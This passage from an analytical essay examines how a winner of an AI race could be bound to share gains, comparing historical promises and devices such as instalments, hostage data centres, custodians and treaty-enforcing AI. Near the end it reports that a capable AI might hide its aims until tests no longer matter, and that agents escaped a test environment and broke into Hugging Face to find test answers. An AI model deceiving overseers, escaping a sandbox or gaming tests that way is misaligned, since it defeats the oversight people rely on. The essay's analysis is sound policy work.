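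Negotiators are trying to extend the exchange to other diseases through an annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it made them. The manufacturer would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a report by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is complete.

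The Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was due in May 2026. Members missed that deadline and moved it to May 2027. Another two-week round ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports progress and a renewed commitment to the new date. Rebel News lists three more rounds, in January, February and March.

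Members disagree about more than percentages. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and genetic databases could take part, and who would oversee the system. African countries want a company to sign its benefit-sharing contract before it sees any samples or data, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Countries lose their leverage once the samples or genetic sequences have been shared. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026, so the annex would not bind its government to let promised doses leave the country.

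### A hundred billion dollars a year

In the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), rich countries committed to a "goal" of raising $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate projects in developing countries. The accord linked the money to "meaningful mitigation actions" (efforts by the recipients to limit their emissions), but did not specify how much each action would earn. The conference did not formally adopt the accord, but governments adopted the goal in a formal decision the following year.

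The promise had a sum and a date, but it was a joint one. No country had a share of its own, so none could be said to have defaulted when the total fell short, and no court could order payment. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tracked the money at the donors' request:

| Year | Total raised |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion |
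| 2021 | $89.6 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion |

The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) shows that donors reached the goal two years late and then passed it by a growing margin. But they had not adjusted the goal for inflation. American consumer prices rose by about 46% between 2009 and 2024, so the 2024 total was worth roughly $93 billion in 2009 dollars, and by that measure the donors have never met the goal. A windfall clause linked to world output, like the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, would avoid this problem.

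The accord also did not define what counted toward the pledge. It allowed public and private money from "a wide variety of sources", and the OECD counts loans and private investment that public money helped to attract. Public finance fell by 2.6% in 2024 to $101.6 billion, while private finance rose by a third, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). Loans made up most of the public money, and low-income countries received only 7% of the total, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Final figures for 2025, the last year of the pledge, will not be ready before 2027. Governments have already set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035.

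### Which promises held up

The table treats the two Ukrainian promises separately, and likewise the two halves of the nuclear bargain.

| Promise | What the other side gave up | When it fell due | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel for Ukraine | Warheads, in stages | Within ten months, alongside the first 200 warheads | Ukraine, by stopping shipments | Paid |
| Respect for Ukraine's borders | The whole arsenal | Indefinitely, after the warheads had gone | Nobody | Russia broke it from 2014 |
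| Civilian nuclear help | The right to build nuclear weapons | Continuously | Nobody directly | Largely kept |
| Nuclear disarmament | The same | No date | Nobody | Large cuts, but no disarmament |
| Shared seabed mining | Support for a package that included naval passage | When mining began | The Authority, over members only | Weakened before it fell due |
| Pandemic flu vaccine | Virus samples | In the next flu pandemic | The WHO, under contract | Untested |
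| Other pandemic products | Samples and genetic data | In the next pandemic | Still under negotiation | No final text |
| Climate money | Loosely defined efforts to limit emissions | 2020, later extended to 2025 | Nobody | Two years late, much of it in loans |

Ukraine offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because some of the same governments promised it both nuclear fuel and respect for its borders within a year. Russia delivered the fuel, under a promise that set an amount, a date and a matching step by Ukraine. It broke the open-ended promise to respect the border, which mattered most after Ukraine had no warheads left to withhold. But supplying fuel was also a small sacrifice for removing a neighbour's nuclear weapons, whereas respecting the border meant continuing to forgo territory that a later Russian leader wanted. The comparison can't show how much of the difference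 came from precise terms and how much from timing or from what Russia had to give up.

The climate pledge's fixed sum and date helped even without a contract. Everyone could see that the donors were late and by how much, so recipients had a specific complaint to make each year. Article VI contains nothing so definite for other countries to cite. But making one term precise can shift the dispute to another, and in the climate case it shifted to which kinds of money should count.

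The 1982 seabed terms were more detailed than any of the others, but the countries that would have had to pay could refuse to join, and they got most of what they wanted by refusing. A leading AI lab that expects to win would be in a similar position. The flu framework's contracts partly avoid this problem because a vaccine maker that wants the samples has to sign.

Promises that came due after the other side had given up its leverage did worse than the exchange carried out step by step. This pattern fits the theory of commitment, but it rests on only two bad outcomes and one good one. The seabed and climate pledges involved no comparable loss of power, so they aren't evidence either way. Companies have also changed promises before they became expensive, as OpenAI did with its profit cap.

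### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these cases had a winner with a decisive advantage. Russia came closest, since Ukraine could not compel it to do anything. Other countries could still impose sanctions, freeze its reserves and arm Ukraine, but Russia broke its promise anyway. This gives little reason to expect better from a winner that nobody can punish, although a very rich winner could more easily afford to keep its promise.

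Most of the promisers were not racing against the countries they made promises to. Climate donors were not competing with recipients, and vaccine makers do not compete with the countries that send them samples. The cases therefore help show whether promisers keep their promises, but only the nuclear ones offer much evidence about whether a promise makes a rival hold back. Even in those cases, few of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had been serious competitors of the superpowers.

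The amounts were also much smaller than an AI race would require. The climate money raised in 2024 was about 0.2% of the rich countries' combined output, and part of it was private investment or loans that borrowers will repay. In the example of the two equal labs with a 20% added chance of disaster, the winner had to hand over 29% of the prize.

Negotiations over sharing have been slow as well. Governments took 12 years to settle terms for the seabed that industrial countries would accept. They began work on the pandemic annex in July 2025, so if they finish in May 2027 it will have taken 22 months, longer than the 18-month takeoff period in Gan's scenario.

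## What could make the promise binding?

Past promises held up best when each side delivered while the other could still respond. An AI race may leave the loser unable to respond, so most ways to bind the winner either make the payment happen earlier or preserve the loser's ability to respond to a breach.

### Paying before the race ends

A leader could deliver some of what it promises while the race is still on, since a winner can't withhold what its rival already has. It could ship chips to the rival, publish its designs, or transfer assets to an owner in a country it doesn't control. To break the promise, the winner would then have to take something back, probably by force, whereas it can break an ordinary promise by doing nothing. Giving the rival shares in the leading company is weaker protection, because the company can still dilute them.

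Early payment makes sense when one side is ahead, since two evenly matched rivals that paid each other the same amount would end up where they started. It also moves the temptation to cheat from the leader to the laggard, which, as Stafford and Trager point out, can take a lump sum and keep racing.

Instalments limit what either side can lose. Suppose a laggard that keeps racing has a 30% chance of winning a prize of 100, so its place in the race is worth 30. The leader carries on while the laggard holds back, and each half-year of this costs the laggard 5 percentage points. At the end of each half-year, once inspectors have confirmed the restraint, the leader pays 5. After three years the laggard has received 30 and is out of the race. The table shows the position just before each payment:

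| Payment due | Laggard's chance if it races again | Laggard's loss if this payment never comes | What the leader saves by stopping payments | What the leader risks by stopping payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 20% | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Third | 15% | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Fourth | 10% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Fifth | 5% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Sixth | 0% | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The laggard never has more than 5 at risk, whereas a single payment at the end would put all 30 at risk. The leader pays only after the laggard has held back, so it loses money only if the inspectors miss cheating, and then only 5 for each half-year they miss.

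At every step, though, the leader would save 5 more by stopping than it would risk, so it keeps paying only if avoiding the danger of a renewed race is worth more than 5 to it. Monthly payments of about 0.83 would cut this difference to 0.83. Smaller, more frequent payments therefore make the arrangement more stable, as long as inspectors can keep up.

The leader has no selfish reason to make the sixth payment, because by then the laggard has no chance of winning and the leader has no race to fear. A laggard that foresees this will go back to racing before the last half-year. The leader can foresee that too, so it has nothing to gain from making the fifth payment, and the same reasoning can undo every earlier payment.

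Chips would help, because they give the laggard new leverage as its old leverage declines. But a fixed stock of chips loses importance quickly. If the leader's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his model of the takeoff period, chips equal to 10% of that power at delivery would equal only 2.5% a year later. The leader would have to keep delivering chips, and the laggard would again depend on the leader's word.

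### How fast a breach must come to light

Instalments also depend on detecting cheating in time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries that pause capability research. The follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from discoveries that spread from the leader. If it secretly kept working while the leader paused, it would gain less from the leader's discoveries as the gap closed, and would need 12 months to catch up.

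During the pause both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a secret advance would take less time. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth. In Gan's example this happens in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it means the agreement never works. If both countries commit to matching safety research that the other can verify, the pause can last until month 25.5.

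Gan assumed the national payoffs and based the calibration on a scenario, so the exact months mean little. The direction of the result still matters for early payment. In the calibration, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months and take about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter. Chips that preserve a laggard's threat therefore also leave less time to respond to it, and the half-yearly inspections in the schedule above could come too late.

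### Paying in discoveries

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader compensates its rival with technology instead of money. The two states compete over many rounds, and in each round a state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. The contest ends when one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that occurs at some unknown level of knowledge and brings that state a lasting gain and its rival a lasting loss.

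Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes one older discovery to the laggard, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the terms, both race from then on.

The pact needs no court because each side can punish the other any time before the breakthrough. If the leader stopped sharing, its rival would be as close behind as when they made the pact. If the laggard resumed research, it would lose a stream of free discoveries that the leader had already tested. Accidents are also less common because only one state is experimenting. Under a money deal, the gap keeps widening and the laggard's threat to resume research weakens, as in the instalment schedule. That problem is worst when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is still far off. In other cases, money works as well as technology, or better.

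Whether the pact holds also depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. A laggard close behind has a good chance of overtaking, so it prefers to race, and a leader far ahead has little to fear, so it prefers to keep its discoveries. If the breakthrough matters a great deal and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would do research, the pact can hold only at some distance in between. In one of the worked examples, it holds only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one behind, the laggard breaks the pact, and at three or more, the leader does. If ordinary advances are more valuable still, the pact fails at every gap.

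This pact is easier to reach when the stakes are high, which complicates the case for lowering them. In the same example, a state loses four times as much by losing the race as it gains by winning. When Stafford and Trager cut that loss to a quarter of its size, the laggard accepts the pact whatever the gap, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears a race enough to share anything. A promise to compensate the loser also makes losing less harmful, so it could remove the leader's reason to keep sharing technology. The two kinds of bargain may therefore not work well together.

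In one version of the model, the promise can work even though the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, because the leader has to hand over a discovery on a fixed timetable. But a leader with a run of bad luck may have nothing to hand over, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

Stafford and Trager compare the pact to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several of the countries that objected to the first American-Soviet draft could have built a bomb within ten years, according to a 1958 American intelligence assessment. The superpowers then added provisions on civilian nuclear technology. But some of the studies Stafford and Trager cite find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, which is the danger of giving a rival technology in exchange for its restraint.

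In AI, harmless and dangerous knowledge are harder to tell apart than a reactor and a bomb. The pact also works best when the breakthrough seems far away. If both sides expected it within months, the laggard would have few free discoveries left to lose by racing. The pact requires nothing of the winner after the breakthrough, which avoids the problem of a winner that refuses to pay but also leaves the loser with no share of the largest gains.

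### Holding computers hostage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario of an American-Chinese slowdown, makes a similar threat part of the agreement and calls it mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, explains the terms in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview:

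- The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its new ones in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland.
- The chips need a regular code from the rival country, and stop working if the codes stop.
- If the rival's troops moved in, the staff would probably destroy the chips before leaving, so nobody would capture them.
- Companies publish what they do in their research data centres as they do it, so that anyone can spot a dangerous project.

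Each side also keeps a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", according to *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*. The two stocks roughly match the balance of computing power before the deal, so that if the deal fails, both countries return to about where they started instead of racing with everything they have built since.

The scenario would also give other countries a share of the wealth, but the threat isn't meant to enforce that. Kokotajlo wants destruction to have such serious consequences that no government would resort to it over a tariff, and by the same reasoning none would resort to it over a late payment. The threat can protect the balance of power, though, and that balance gives a rich country a reason to keep paying.

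Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5 to 20%, and gives roughly even odds that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a 2.5 to 10% chance that governments will try the deal and keep it working for a decade. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to act, at around 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even under Plan A there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

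Forethought doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear first strike, but here it would deter the punishment, because China would know that if it destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. A cheat could also copy its models elsewhere before its data centres were destroyed. China would fare especially badly, because falling back on cold storage would return it to a tenth of America's computing power. The punishment would have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by then those would make up most of the physical economy.

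Kokotajlo accepts that a country might fail to act. He argues that governments would act despite the drawbacks if a rival's project frightened them enough, so inaction would mean they thought things would probably turn out well. Even then, the world would have had several years of slower, public research. This is a fair answer to concerns about accidents but a weaker one to concerns about broken promises, because a government that judged its rival probably friendly would give up its last leverage without being sure the rival would keep its word.

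Friedman argues that the exposed data centres also invite seizure, sabotage or hasty destruction during a false alarm, and that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations even though they have interests of their own.

The agreement also has no way to settle disputes short of destruction, according to the online critique *AI 2040*. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until both countries agree to the ban. The critic expects governments to want rules before they put their economies at a rival's mercy, and suspects that Beijing would reject any rule Washington would accept. Radar can show that a rival has launched missiles, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a rival's AI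 research had become dangerous.

The scenario's writers replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and preferred the loose version. They said they would gladly adopt a specific procedure if someone proposed a better one, and that transparency plus the threat of destruction would be a large improvement on the present. Kokotajlo adds that governments would settle most disagreements with the usual tools, such as tariffs. That may be enough for disputes about research, but a promise to share gains also needs someone to decide how much the winner owes and whether it has paid.

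### Spreading power and using custodians

Plan A would also prevent anyone from getting far enough ahead to ignore the rest. When companies publish their research, others in many countries can catch up, and *Five counterintuitive insights* predicts that AI will become like the car industry, with many competing suppliers. A country that broke a promise would then face rivals that could still retaliate.

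Publication also gives a lab less reason to rush, because it gains less from a discovery that its competitors can soon copy. For the same reason, it would gain little from safety discoveries, so the author suggests large public subsidies to compensate. Secret projects would benefit from publication too. The author estimates that 38% of total progress would leak to them under full publication, compared with 7% if researchers worked in long-term isolation.

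Hostage-taking becomes harder to arrange as more countries become powerful. If Europe caught up, for example, Forethought says some European data centres would have to be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could then no longer stop a European breach without China's help, and it could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together. A commenter on *AI 2040* raises the wider problem that the countries and companies carrying out such a plan could always do better by keeping the power for themselves, so outsiders would still depend on their goodwill.

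A custodian could hold part of the payment until the race is over. Suppose two equal labs each deposit 10 with the custodian, who will give the winner's deposit to the loser and return the loser's own. With a 20% added chance of disaster, the loser had to expect about 29, so an equal split, which promises the loser 50, was enough only if the winner was at least 58% likely to pay. With 10 of that 50 guaranteed, the winner has to be only about 48% likely to pay the other 40.

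The deposit has to keep its value without the winner's help. Gold, land or chips in the custodian's country would do, but a bond issued by the winner would not, because its value depends on the winner repaying it. Someone must also decide who has lost, which is difficult if the race never clearly ends. Labs and states can deposit only what they already own, which may be worth much less than the gains from winning.

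The custodian must also be beyond the winner's reach. A small neutral country's weakness makes it easy to trust but also easy to threaten. A strong country may use the deposit for its own ends, as Western governments did when they froze Russia's reserves in 2022. Under Plan A, Mongolia and Canada would act somewhat like custodians, and Kokotajlo expects this to give them real power, because they too could destroy the data centres on their territory.

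Domestic law could bind the winner's government. Kokotajlo suggests that any American framework for regulating AI should give the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversight of the president's decisions, to stop power concentrating in the presidency. Congress could similarly protect a promise by placing a rival's share in a separate fund and letting courts order its release. That would help the promise survive a change of president.

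A later act of Congress can override an earlier treaty in American courts, and many treaties give nobody a right to sue. A foreign rival cannot defend its fund by voting. The arrangement would also fail if a leader controlled an AI workforce and no longer needed judges or officials to cooperate.

### An AI that keeps the promise

All these devices leave people free to change their minds. Bostrom, and later William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discussed AI systems that would carry out a treaty even if their owner later wanted something else. If rivals built such a system together while each could still walk away, the winner would not later get to decide whether to share. For instance, a system running the winner's data centres might reserve 30% of their capacity for the loser each year and ignore an order to stop.

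To repair the hostage arrangement, Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. Plan A goes much further, but later. Around 2040, once governments are certain that the AI systems are trustworthy, they give those systems what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, including control of nuclear weapons. Elected and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles for a leader attempting a coup.

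A rival would have to check several things before relying on such a system:

| What the rival must verify | How far it could do so in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The system in operation is the one both sides inspected | Partly, for a model file, but not across a rival's data centres |
| It will keep to the treaty in situations it has never met, including an order to stop | No |
| Its builders have not given it a hidden loyalty | No |
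| The information it acts on is true | Only as far as inspectors can check it |
| Its owner cannot retrain it, disconnect it or work around it | Partly for a simple chip lock, not for a general system on the owner's territory |

The first row is the closest to being solved. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment Plan A needs to monitor data centres would take one or two years to develop. The second and third rows are much harder, because tests show only how a system behaves during tests. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with the wrong aims might realise this and hide its aims until it no longer needed to. He also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. A developer that fails to contain its own model during a test cannot show a rival how that model would behave in a crisis years later.

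Simpler devices are easier to trust. A chip that stops working when it no longer receives its codes does only one thing, and engineers from both countries could examine its design, although Kokotajlo concedes that someone might hack it or build in a backdoor. But the chip can't detect whether a promise has been broken, so a government must still decide when to withhold the codes, with the same doubts and drawbacks as before.

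A reliable enforcer would also carry out mistakes reliably. It might bomb data centres on a false alarm, or enforce terms that both sides had come to regret. Letting both sides amend the treaty together would solve the second problem, but a winner with a decisive advantage could then force the loser to consent. The enforcer would have to tell a free agreement from a coerced one, and nobody in 2026 could verify that it would do that either.

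### How much enforcement each device needs afterwards

The table ranks the devices from the least enforcement needed after the race ends to the most.

| Device | Enforcement needed after the race ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Early transfer that nobody can recall | None, unless the winner tries to take it back | The laggard may take it and keep racing |
| Shared discoveries | None, because nothing more is due | The loser gets no share of the final gains |
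| AI that carries out the treaty | None from people, if it works | Nobody can verify such a system in 2026 |
| Deposit with a custodian | The custodian must resist the winner | It covers only what the parties already own |
| Several powers at the frontier | The others must stay strong and willing to retaliate | They may side with the winner, or one may pull ahead |
| Hostage data centres | A rival must destroy the winner's compute and accept losing its own | The rival may not dare, especially over money |
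| Domestic law | The winner's own courts and legislature must make it pay a foreigner | A later government can change the law |

The first two devices need little enforcement after the breakthrough because they hand over only what the leader has before it. If the prize is worth 100, a loser needs to expect 29, and the leader can hand over 10 in advance, the other 19 must still come from the winner. Until someone can verify an AI enforcer, getting that 19 depends on the last four devices, each of which requires someone to stand up to the winner.
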